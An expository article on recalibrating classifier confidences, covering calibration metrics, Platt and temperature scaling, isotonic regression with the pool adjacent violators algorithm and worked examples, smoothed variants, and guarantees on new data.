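# Recalibrating classifier confidences with isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS predictors

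## What it means for a confidence to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or scans into those with a tumour and those without. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each decision, which people read as the chance that the decision is right. This reading is often wrong. Suppose a spam filter marks 1,000 emails as spam with 90% confidence, and 750 of them are spam. The filter may still be useful, but anyone who takes the 90% at face value will expect 100 mistakes when there are 250.

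Recalibration changes the reported confidence without changing the filter itself. It uses examples with known answers to match each of the filter's outputs to a probability, so that the 90% becomes 75%. Isotonic regression does this by finding the non-decreasing curve that best maps a classifier's outputs to probabilities. A Venn-ABERS predictor runs isotonic regression twice for each new case and returns two probabilities, with a mathematical guarantee about the pair.

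With two categories, one is the positive class (here, spam) and the other the negative class. A *score* is the number a classifier gives a case before recalibration, with higher scores favouring the positive class. It need not be a probability. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes, scores a case by its signed distance from that boundary, so a score can be −3 or 12. A *confidence* is the probability assigned to a prediction being right. If an email has a 0.2 probability of being spam, the natural prediction is "legitimate" and the confidence is 0.8.

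A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out positive, whatever the value of p. Write f(X) for the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn case X, and let Y be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The condition is then

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

*Overconfidence* means a stated confidence above the observed rate of being right, as with the spam filter, and *underconfidence* means one below it.

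A single forecast cannot confirm or refute calibration. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecaster may still be calibrated, and checking takes a long run of 80% days. A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every case the same probability, the overall share of positives. Such a model is useless for telling one case from another.

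Calibration is still useful because it lets people use a classifier's confidence directly in decisions. Suppose deleting a legitimate email costs four times as much as letting a spam message through. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that a positive prediction is worth acting on only when its probability exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. Here that threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The filter's confidence of 90% is above it, so the emails are deleted. At the true probability of 75%, however, deleting an email costs 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit on average, while letting it through costs only 0.75.

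A classifier that ranks cases well can still be poorly calibrated, which matters when a decision depends on the probability itself. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan studied a charity that had to choose which past donors to write to. Each letter cost $0.68, so writing was worthwhile only when the probability of a gift times its likely size exceeded $0.68. The probability has to exceed 6.8% for a likely gift of $10, and about 1.4% for a likely gift of $50. Ranking donors by how likely they are to give doesn't show which of them are above these thresholds.

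### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of positives on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Since exact probabilities seldom repeat, people usually group the forecasts into ranges, called bins, and plot one point per bin.

The practice of comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them (53%), so the point for this group lies above the diagonal on a reliability diagram. The point for the seven forecasts in the 70s is also above the diagonal, because it rained after 86% of them. Forecasts in the 20s and 30s matched the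 outcomes closely, with rain after 23% and 33% of them.

A point above the diagonal indicates underconfidence if the predicted probability is above one half, and overconfidence if it is below. If a classifier gives some cases a 0.7 probability of being positive and 86% of them are, its confidence was too low. If it gives other cases a probability of 0.1 and 20% of them are positive, its confidence was too high, because it predicted "negative" with a confidence of 0.9 and was right only 80% of the time. An underconfident classifier's probabilities are too close to one half, so its curve is steeper than the diagonal, with points below it on the left and above it on the right. An overconfident classifier's curve is flatter than the diagonal.

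Naive Bayes is a standard example of an overconfident classifier. It treats each attribute of a case as independent evidence, but real attributes tend to overlap, so it counts much of the evidence twice. Zadrozny and Elkan note that most of its outputs are too near 0 or 1, even though it often ranks cases well. A classifier can also be overconfident at some outputs and underconfident at others. Silva Filho and colleagues trained a small neural network on 10,000 artificial examples and found it underconfident for outputs below 0.1 and above 0.65, and mostly overconfident in between.

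### Why recalibration needs its own data

Recalibration takes a trained classifier f and fits a second function g, so that a new case x receives the probability g(f(x)). The examples used to fit g form the *calibration set* and should not have been used in training f.

A classifier's scores fit its training examples better than new ones. A decision tree, for example, splits its training cases into increasingly pure groups and uses the share of positives in each group as the score, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Zadrozny and Elkan grew such a tree on a charity's records of 95,412 people, without pruning its small branches. The mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.088 on those people and 0.102 on a new set of 96,367. A recalibration map fitted to the first group would treat the extreme scores as accurate, so the recalibrated scores would still be overconfident on the second.

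Holding back examples to fit the map leaves fewer for training the classifier. Zadrozny and Elkan recommend giving the classifier the larger share, because it has far more to estimate than the map does. For naive Bayes, they judged the split unnecessary and used all the data for both steps. John Platt's alternative is to divide the training data into three parts, train on two, and collect scores on the third. Rotating the parts yields three classifiers, each with its own map, and the final probability is the average of the three.

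Recalibration leaves the classifier unchanged and needs only its outputs, so it works on any black box, including a model the user cannot inspect or retrain (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). *CalArena* also cautions that calibration sets are usually small, so the map g has to come from a restricted family of functions. The methods differ mainly in which restriction they impose.

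### Scoring the probabilities

A diagram shows where the probabilities are wrong, but comparing two methods requires a numerical measure. Three are in common use, and four of the spam filter's emails are enough to compute them. The filter gave each email a 0.9 probability of being spam; three are spam (y = 1) and one is not (y = 0).

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

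Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The three spam emails contribute 0.01 each and the legitimate one contributes 0.81, so the score is 0.84/4 = 0.21. Had the filter given all four a probability of 0.75, the score would have been (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625)/4 = 0.1875, which is better because lower scores are better. Brier's 1950 definition sums over both classes, which doubles these scores and often causes confusion when comparing papers.

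The *log loss* is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

The log loss is (3 × 0.105 + 2.303)/4 = 0.655 at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.562 at 0.75. Most of the 0.655 comes from the single legitimate email, which the filter had given only a 0.1 probability of being legitimate. If that probability had been 0, the log loss would have been infinite, however good the other three forecasts were.

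Both measures are *proper scoring rules*: their expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. With q = 0.75, the formula gives the 0.21 and 0.1875 found above. Some losses that look sensible lack this property. Under the absolute difference |p − y|, a forecaster who knows that q is 0.75 expects a loss of 0.375 from reporting 0.75 but only 0.25 from reporting 1, so this loss rewards exaggeration. A proper score also depends on how well the probabilities separate positive from negative cases, so a low score does not by itself prove calibration.

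*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The usual estimate sorts n predictions into M bins and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |ȳₘ − p̄ₘ|,

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, p̄ₘ their average probability and ȳₘ the share of positives among them. The four emails all fall into one bin, with an average probability of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.75, so the ECE is 0.15. At 0.75 it would be zero.

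When the probabilities differ, the ECE depends on how they are binned. Suppose four new emails have spam probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and all but the second are spam. In a single bin, the average probability and the frequency of spam are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With two bins split at 0.75, the average probability and the frequency differ by 0.15 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.15. With one bin per email, the gaps are 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.35. The Brier score doesn't use bins, so it is 0.175 in every case.

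More data reduces the error in a binned estimate of expected calibration error (ECE), but not fully. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that binning can hide any amount of miscalibration within a bin. Their example is a model whose outputs are all very close to one half, yet each output determines the outcome exactly. The true ECE is one half, but the measured value with two bins is almost zero. Random variation can instead raise the expected estimate, by up to √(M/n) with M bins and n examples, or 0.12 with 15 bins and 1,000 examples. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its number of bins and sample size. Berta and colleagues count this sensitivity among the reasons why two papers can test the same recalibration method and reach opposite conclusions.

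### Other ways to recalibrate

Isotonic regression has several rivals, and most of them assume a shape for the map.

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped sigmoid curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·s + b))), to the scores s, choosing w and b to minimise log loss. Platt designed it for support vector machines, whose scores are unbounded. When the scores are already probabilities, the curve pushes them towards 0 and 1, which helps an underconfident classifier but does little for an overconfident one. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that it can even worsen the calibration of a classifier that was already calibrated.

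*Temperature scaling* is the usual choice for neural networks. A network computes a raw number zⱼ for each class j and gives that class a probability proportional to exp(zⱼ). Temperature scaling replaces zⱼ with zⱼ/t, using one value of t for all classes and inputs, chosen to minimise log loss. With two classes, t = 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75.

Kull and colleagues' *Beta calibration* uses a curve with three parameters, p = 1/(1 + exp(−a ln s + b ln(1 − s) − c)). The curve can bend in either direction, and it leaves the scores unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0, so the method can preserve scores that are already calibrated.

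*Histogram binning* does not assume that the relationship between score and probability follows a particular curve. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted examples by score into ten bins of equal size and gave each new case the share of positives in its bin. This method can produce only ten values, and someone has to choose the number of bins in advance. Isotonic regression also produces steps, but the data determine where they fall, provided that the probability never goes down as the score goes up.

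### History

The statistical method is much older than its use in calibrating classifiers. *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* (Ayer, Brunk and colleagues, 1955) considered a series of experiments whose success probabilities are known to be in order, although the observed success rates may not be. It had applications such as bio-assay (testing substances on living things) and proximity fuzes, which set off a shell near its target. The paper proved that pooling neighbouring rates that are out of order, until none are left, gives the maximum likelihood estimates. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, brought the idea to machine learning as a way to calibrate any classifier that ranks its cases. Later studies found that it sometimes gave badly calibrated probabilities, which prompted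 Vovk and Petej to modify it in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2014), a paper that had circulated since 2012. "Venn" refers to Venn predictors, an earlier family of methods that Vovk helped to develop, and "ABERS" to the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who wrote the 1955 paper.

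## How isotonic regression fits a calibration curve

Isotonic regression starts from the scores s₁, …, sₙ of a calibration set and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. Among all functions g that never decrease as the score rises, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared errors,

Σ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))².

If g did not have to be non-decreasing, the best fit would copy the labels. Its error would be zero, but it would jump between 0 and 1 at every change of label, so it would not help with new cases. When a negative case scores above a positive one, a non-decreasing g cannot give the positive case a 1 and the negative case a 0, so it must have some error on at least one of them.

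The restriction assumes that a higher score means at least as high a chance of being positive. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call this natural, since practitioners routinely dismiss a dip in a calibration curve as an artefact, and add that it makes the estimate less prone to overfitting. The assumption is about averages, so an individual negative case can still score above a positive one. If every positive case scores below every negative one, isotonic regression gives all cases the same value, the overall share of positives, rather than reversing the ranking.

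### Pooling neighbours that are out of order

The usual way to compute g is the pool adjacent violators algorithm, or PAV. It sorts the cases by score and gives each one its own label as a provisional value. Wherever a value is higher than its right-hand neighbour, PAV replaces both with their average. If that average is out of order with a neighbouring value, PAV pools again, weighting each block by the number of cases in it. It stops when the values never decrease from left to right.

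In an example with ten cases, the scores are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The classifier ranks the cases fairly well, apart from a positive one at 0.25 and a negative one at 0.75. PAV needs four poolings to fit the curve.

| Step | Values, from the lowest score to the highest |
|---|---|
| Labels | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
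| Pool cases 3 to 5 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 7 and 8 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 6 to 8 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1 |

The second pooling merges a block of two cases with value 1/2 and a single case with value 0, so the new value is (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0)/3 = 1/3. The result has four blocks, with values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The raw scores, used directly as probabilities, have a Brier score of 0.1825 on these ten cases. The isotonic fit lowers it to 0.1333. All of the remaining error comes from the middle six cases, which form two blocks of three. Each block contributes 2/3 to the sum of squared errors, and dividing the total of 4/3 by ten cases gives 0.1333.

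*Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* gives a version of PAV that restarts its search from the lowest score after every pooling. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, let the algorithm pool any neighbouring pair that is out of order, and the result is the same. Each pooling reduces the number of blocks by one, so n cases need at most n − 1 poolings, and PAV runs in time proportional to n. Sorting the scores first takes longer, on the order of n log n, as Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) note in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*.

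Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores. Oron and Flournoy (2017), who study dose-response trials in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, point out that PAV does not take the values on the horizontal axis as input. If the ten scores above were distances from a support vector machine's boundary, running from −3 to 12 in the same order, the fitted values would be the same. For the same reason, putting the scores through Platt's sigmoid first does not change the fitted values, and Vovk and Petej call that step redundant when isotonic regression follows.

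PAV produces longer blocks on real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied it to 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. The forecasts came from the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 parallel forecasts, so each probability was a multiple of 1/52. PAV assigned 0.125 to all forecasts between 9/52 and 20/52 (17% to 38%), and 0.481 to all those between 21/52 and 42/52 (40% to 81%). On the same 86 days, the Brier score fell from 0.266 to 0.200. Forecasting the overall share of rainy days every time would have scored 0.244, which is better than the raw forecasts.

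### A formula and a picture

The fitted values also have a closed formula, which Brümmer and du Preez take over from Ayer and colleagues. Number the cases in order of score and write r(i, j) for the share of positives among cases i to j. Then

g(sₜ) = max over i ≤ t of [ min over j ≥ t of r(i, j) ].

Each starting point at or before case t has a lowest share of positives, taken over all runs that begin there and extend at least to t. The fitted value for t is the highest of these lowest shares. For the fourth case in the example, the lowest share is 1/5 for runs beginning at the first case (cases 1 to 5), 1/4 for runs beginning at the second, 1/3 at the third, and 0 at the fourth, because the fourth case on its own counts as a run. The highest is 1/3, the same value PAV gives.

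PAV is much faster than working through all these runs, so the formula is mainly useful for proofs. It gives one answer for any set of labels, so the order of pooling cannot matter. It also shows that changing a label from 0 to 1 never lowers any fitted value, because the share of positives does not fall in any run.

The *cumulative sum diagram* plots the number of positives so far (vertical axis) against the number of cases so far (horizontal axis), starting at (0, 0). In the example it passes through (2, 0), (3, 1), (5, 1), (7, 3) and (8, 3) and ends at (10, 5). The slope of a line between any two of its points is the share of positives among the cases between them. The *greatest convex minorant* is the highest curve that stays on or below every point and never becomes less steep, like a string stretched taut underneath the points. In the example it bends at (2, 0), (5, 1) and (8, 3), and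 its slopes are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

These slopes are the isotonic fit. They never decrease, as the restriction on g requires, and each straight piece of the string corresponds to one block.

### One fit for every proper scoring rule

Isotonic regression gives the same curve whether it minimises squared error (the Brier score) or log loss. With most other recalibration methods, the choice of loss affects the result. Platt scaling, for instance, generally fits slightly different sigmoids under the two losses.

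The likelihood of the labels is the product of the probabilities that g gives to the observed outcomes. Log loss is the negative logarithm of that product, divided by n, so minimising log loss is the same as maximising likelihood. Suppose a block has N cases, of which a are positive, and all must share one value q. The squared error is a(1 − q)² + (N − a)q², and the log-likelihood is a ln q + (N − a) ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative of either to zero gives q = a/N. In the ten-case example, the isotonic fit lowers the log loss from 0.526 to 0.382, the minimum over all non-decreasing functions.

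Brümmer and du Preez proved that this holds for every regular proper scoring rule, where "regular" excludes only rules with badly behaved infinities. Earlier proofs had covered convex losses, but some proper scoring rules are not convex, such as the cost of acting on a threshold. If a false positive costs c and a missed positive costs d, this loss jumps as the stated probability crosses c/(c + d). The table gives the total cost over the ten cases for three pairs of costs.

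| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a missed positive | Threshold | Total cost, raw scores | Total cost, isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |

At the threshold of 0.3, if we use the raw scores, we act on every case from 0.35 upwards. This misses the positive at 0.25 and includes three negatives, for a cost of 7 + 9 = 16. The isotonic fit lowers the cut-off to 0.25 and avoids the miss. In all three rows, no cut-off on these scores has a lower cost than the one from the isotonic fit.

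The cumulative sum diagram shows why. If the user acts on every case after the i-th, the total cost is, up to a constant, (c + d) times the difference between the diagram's height at i and the threshold times i. The best cut-off is therefore the first point of the diagram touched by a line that rises from below with a slope equal to the threshold. That point is a corner of the taut string, where the slope passes from below the threshold to above it. Comparing the fitted values with the threshold gives the same corner, so a single fit works for all thresholds.

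Every regular proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of such threshold costs, so a curve that is best at every threshold is also best under every such rule. In Brümmer and du Preez's version of this mixture, the log loss weights all thresholds equally, while the Brier score gives most of its weight to those near one half. Their own proof instead follows the algorithm. Within a block, the loss never rises as the common value moves towards the share of positives from either side. When two neighbouring blocks are out of order, the lowest loss possible without breaking the order therefore comes from giving both the same value, and the best such value is the share of positives in the two blocks combined.

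*Isotonic* means "of equal order". Isotonic regression requires only that the fitted curve never decrease as the score rises, and this loose restriction lets it avoid trading accuracy at one threshold against accuracy at another on the data it is fitted to. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), a paper on speaker recognition, contrasts this with methods that fit a straight line to the scores, which have to make that trade because they can adjust only a slope and an intercept.

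On the data used for fitting, isotonic regression therefore always scores at least as well as Platt scaling, beta calibration or the raw scores under any proper scoring rule, as long as their curves are also non-decreasing, so a comparison on those data cannot show which method is better. *Likelihood-ratio calibration* notes that a PAV fit to one data set is no longer optimal on another.

Brümmer and du Preez extend the result to cases where positives are more or less common in use than in the calibration set. Reweighting the positives leaves the blocks unchanged and multiplies the odds in every block by the same factor. If each positive in the ten-case example counts double, the value 1/3 (odds of 1 to 2) becomes 1/2 (1 to 1), and 2/3 (2 to 1) becomes 4/5 (4 to 1). The values 0 and 1 do not change. Speaker recognition systems can therefore use one fit across settings with widely different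 shares of genuine matches.

### Why the fit is calibrated on its own data

Each fitted value is the share of positives in its block. This holds at the start, when every case is its own block, and pooling preserves it, because the weighted average of two blocks' shares is the share of positives in the merged block. So among the calibration cases that receive the value 1/3, exactly one third are positive. The ECE on the calibration cases, with one bin for each fitted value, is therefore zero.

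Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, show that a method that sorts cases into bins is calibrated on its own data exactly when each bin's value is the average label in the bin. Isotonic regression meets this condition, but so do a decision tree that reports the share of positives in each leaf and a method that copies the labels. Calibration on the fitting data is therefore easy to achieve, and they stress that it does not guarantee calibration on new cases.

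In the ten-case example, calibration in this sense accounts for little of the fall in the Brier score. With the four blocks as bins, the raw scores already had an ECE of only 0.05. Replacing each raw score with its block's average score, without using any labels, would lower the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.1375. Replacing the four averages with the observed shares lowers it further, to 0.1333. Most of the gain came from flattening stretches where the scores happened to rank these particular cases in the wrong order.

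If the scores are already calibrated on the fitting data, PAV has nothing to pool and returns them unchanged. Dimitriadis and colleagues use this fact to draw reliability diagrams by plotting the PAV fit against the original forecasts and reading any distance from the diagonal as miscalibration. The blocks act as bins, so nobody has to choose how many there are. For another set of rain forecasts at Niamey, switching between 9, 10 and 11 equal bins had drastically changed the look of the ordinary diagram.

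### What the user still has to decide

PAV gives values only at the calibration scores, and it has no rule of its own for ties. Cases with the same score must share a probability if g is to be a function of the score. Vovk and colleagues merge these cases before fitting, using their average label as the starting value and their number as the weight. For example, two cases at 0.25 with labels 0 and 1 start as one block with the value 1/2. If the algorithm treated them as separate and sorted the negative case first, it could give 0 to the negative case and 1 to the positive one.

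Vovk and colleagues call the curve's values between two neighbouring calibration scores "somewhat arbitrary", because any value between the two fitted values keeps the curve non-decreasing. In the example, a new case with a score of 0.52 falls between 0.45, where the fit is 1/3, and 0.55, where it is 2/3. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel's step function uses the value on the left, 1/3. Vovk and Petej's 2014 experiments used the value at the nearest calibration score, which gives 2/3. Linear interpolation, used by *IsotonicRegression* in the popular Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.57. The differences shrink as calibration scores become dense, but with a small calibration set they can change which side of a threshold a case falls on.

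A new score may also lie outside the range of the calibration scores. By default, scikit-learn then returns "not a number", which marks a missing result. The user can have it raise an error instead, or return the fitted value at the nearest end of the range.

Isotonic regression can also give fitted values of exactly 0 and 1. If the lowest-scoring calibration case is negative, its fitted value is always 0, however few cases share that value, and if the highest-scoring one is positive, its fitted value is always 1. A single new positive case with a probability of 0, or a negative one with a probability of 1, then makes the log loss infinite. The common remedy is clipping, which keeps all probabilities between a lower and an upper bound, and scikit-learn has settings for both. A positive case at the lower bound has a log loss of 4.6 if the bound is 0.01 and 6.9 if it is 0.001. Vovk and Petej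 also call such fixes "somewhat arbitrary".

A bound can instead come from the data. *Predicting 5-Year Mortality After Prosthetic Joint Infection*, a study of 13,371 patients, sorted predictions into ten groups by predicted risk and clipped the isotonic fit to the range between the groups' lowest and highest death rates. It then compared the fit with Platt scaling and beta calibration by Brier score, and chose a smoother method whenever the scores were within 0.002 of each other. That tolerance is a sensible guard against isotonic regression's advantage on its fitting data, though 0.002 is a judgement call. Clipping also loses a little of PAV's calibration on the fitting data, because the outermost blocks are no longer assigned their own fraction of positives.

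### Smoothing the steps

The most common complaint about isotonic regression is its flat stretches. In the ten-case example, scores of 0.25 and 0.45 both become 1/3, so the recalibrated probabilities no longer distinguish cases that the classifier did. Brümmer and du Preez reply that proper scoring rules measure information, so a fit that minimises them has kept the information that matters. They add that giving each flat stretch a tiny upward slope would restore the ranking and barely change the score. Their reply is convincing for the fitting data, where the order within a block did not help. In a new sample, the classifier's order within a block may well carry information, and smoothed variants of isotonic regression are designed to keep it.

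Oron and Flournoy's *centred isotonic regression* changes the standard method least. It runs PAV, shrinks each block to a single point at the average score of its cases, and joins the points with straight lines. Blocks made up entirely of 0s or entirely of 1s keep their original points. If shrinking a block leaves an end of the range uncovered, a flat piece fills the gap. In the example, the points are (0.15, 0), (0.35, 1/3), (0.65, 2/3) and (0.85, 1), with flat pieces beyond the first and last. A score of 0.25 now gets 1/6 and a score of 0.45 gets 4/9.

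Suppose the true probability rises from one score to the next, but the observed share falls in the sample. The share on the left is then probably too high by chance, the share on the right too low, or both. Pooling the two shares into a flat stretch removes only part of this error, because the true curve rises there. The pooled average is about right somewhere in the middle of the stretch, so centring places it there. Oron and Flournoy show that this placement is exact only if the labels are equally variable at both scores. Centring should therefore give probabilities that are too low near 0 and too high near 1, which makes a classifier overconfident. Oron and Flournoy tried a correction that re-weights the cases and found it generally not worth the complication. Their setting also favours centring, because it has a handful of fixed doses and a true curve that almost everyone expects to rise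 strictly. A classifier's scores are usually all different, and its true curve may not rise everywhere.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, places each block's value at the median score of the block instead, adds the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and again joins everything with straight lines. For two neighbouring blocks with medians m₁ and m₂ and values v₁ and v₂, a score s between the medians gets

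v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)(s − m₁)/(m₂ − m₁).

The extra end points define the curve for scores outside the calibration range, provided those scores lie between 0 and 1. They don't remove fitted values of 0 and 1. In the example, every score up to 0.10 still gets a fitted value of 0.

Curves can replace the straight lines. Jiang and colleagues' 2011 method, as Resin describes it, picks a point from each block's range of scores and joins the points with cubic pieces that meet without corners. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, a study of programs that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease, tested this method alongside SplineCalib, which fits a smooth cubic spline to the scores without first doing an isotonic fit.

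Other variants change the fitting itself by adding elements that plain isotonic regression doesn't use. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) review several in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*. Near-isotonic regression lets the curve decrease but penalizes each decrease. A Bayesian version uses a prior distribution and averages over many plausible non-decreasing curves, which moderates extreme estimates. A third variant merges blocks until each has enough cases to estimate its share of positives with a required level of certainty.

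Smoothing worsens the fit to the ten cases. Centred isotonic regression has a Brier score of 0.2006, and Resin's interpolation, with the medians of the end blocks at 0.10 and 0.90, has 0.1906. Both are worse than the raw scores (0.1825) and the plain isotonic fit (0.1333). A strictly rising curve has to give the negatives at 0.35 and 0.45 a higher probability than the positive at 0.25. This is a correction if that positive was a fluke and a loss otherwise, but ten labels are too few to tell which.

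## How well an isotonic fit holds on new data

Ten labels are too few to determine the true calibration curve, so suppose the classifier in the ten-case example was perfectly calibrated, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Recalibration then has nothing to correct, but the isotonic fit still replaces the scores with its four values. If each new case takes the value at the nearest calibration score, every case scoring below 0.2 gets a probability of 0, although 10% of these cases are positive. Every case scoring above 0.8 gets a probability of 1, although only 90% are positive. On new cases, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.167 to 0.177, even though the same fit lowered both on the ten cases used for fitting.

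Part of this error is sampling noise, because a block of two or three cases gives only a rough estimate of the share of positives. The rest arises because PAV picks its blocks after seeing the labels, which tends to make an isotonic fit overconfident at both ends. By the closed formula, the value at the highest score is the largest share of positives in any run of cases that ends there, and the value at the lowest score is the smallest share in any run that starts there. If the labels were coin flips unrelated to the score, the correct curve would be flat at one half, but the fit would give the top case a probability of 1 in half of all samples.

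The noise in an isotonic fit grows with the number of blocks. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, explain that using too many bins overfits the calibration set, while using too few makes the probabilities uninformative. In isotonic regression, the data determine the number of blocks, so any guarantee for new cases needs a limit on how many blocks the data can produce.

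### A limit on the number of blocks

If the labels can be any number, an isotonic fit can return as many distinct values as there are cases, because PAV has nothing to pool when the labels rise steadily with the score. Labels of 0 and 1 limit the number of distinct values, and Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) worked out the exact maximum in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*.

Their argument is based on counting fractions. A block's value is its number of positives divided by its number of cases, so a block with value 1/3 needs at least three cases and one with value 2/7 at least seven. No two blocks share a value, so n cases produce the most blocks when the blocks use the fractions that need the fewest cases: 0 and 1 need one case each, 1/2 needs two, 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, and so on. Ten cases are enough for 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. The labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1,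 1, 0, 1 produce these five blocks, compared with four in the earlier ten-case example.

For larger samples, number theory gives an estimate of the maximum number of blocks. On average, about 0.61b fractions in lowest terms have denominator b. Using every denominator up to K gives about 0.30K² blocks and takes about 0.20K³ cases, so n cases can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) blocks. That is 89 blocks for 1,000 cases and roughly 8,800 for a million. In a 2023 paper, Dimitriadis and co-authors had already proved a limit of 3 × n^(2/3), or 300 blocks for 1,000 cases.

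The number of blocks reaches its maximum only when the labels are arranged in a very unusual way. When the labels are a rising curve plus normally distributed noise, the expected number of blocks grows no faster than n^(1/3). Based on simulations, Rossellini and colleagues think this also holds for independent cases with binary labels. At that rate, a thousand times more data would produce about ten times as many blocks, compared with up to a hundred times as many in the worst case.

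### From the block limit to the ECE

For a curve made of steps, the ECE on new data is

ECE = Σ Pⱼ |aⱼ − μⱼ|,

where Pⱼ is the chance that a new case falls in block j, aⱼ is the fitted value and μⱼ the true share of positives there. If k blocks divide n calibration cases evenly, each share rests on n/k cases and is typically off by something on the order of √(k/n). Putting in the largest possible k, which is proportional to n^(2/3), gives an error proportional to n^(−1/6).

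The full proof also covers blocks of unequal size. Its bound has an extra factor of √(log n) because the labels determine where the blocks fall, so the error estimate must hold for every interval of scores at once. The ECE of isotonic regression on new data therefore goes to zero as n grows, however the labels depend on the scores, as long as the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the labels are binary. Rossellini and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee for isotonic regression with so few assumptions.

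The guarantee is asymptotic. With the constants from the proof, the bound on the ECE stays above 1, the largest possible ECE, until the calibration set passes a billion cases. The proof also allows the observed number of blocks in place of the maximum, but even with 100 blocks from a million cases, the bound is 0.30. The paper describes the result as loose, partly because independent data should produce far fewer blocks than the maximum.

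Calibration error shrinks faster under a mild assumption about the true curve. Van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, studied models that predict how much a treatment will help each patient. They proved that after isotonic recalibration the mean squared calibration error shrinks like n^(−2/3), plus a term for quantities that must be estimated in treatment studies but do not arise in plain classification. The ECE is at most the square root of the mean squared calibration error, so it shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3).

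Their condition is that the true curve has finite *total variation*, the sum of all its rises and falls. A curve that climbs from 0 to 0.8, dips to 0.6 and climbs to 1 has a total variation of 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4. The curve may have jumps, and it need not rise throughout. For example, if the true rate is 0.6 for low scores and 0.4 for an equal number of high ones, PAV pools nearly everything at about 0.5 in a large sample, which is calibrated but no longer separates the two groups. Only a curve that oscillates without end violates the condition, and that is hard to imagine in practice, so n^(−1/3) is the more realistic guide for most users.

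### Why Platt scaling has no such guarantee

Platt's sigmoid maps each score to a different probability, so if the scores vary continuously, a sample contains at most one label for each probability. If a classifier's outputs are all very close to one half and each case has an even chance of being positive, its ECE is close to 0. But no finite sample is enough to distinguish it from the classifier in the first section whose outputs look the same but determine the outcome exactly, which has an ECE of one half.

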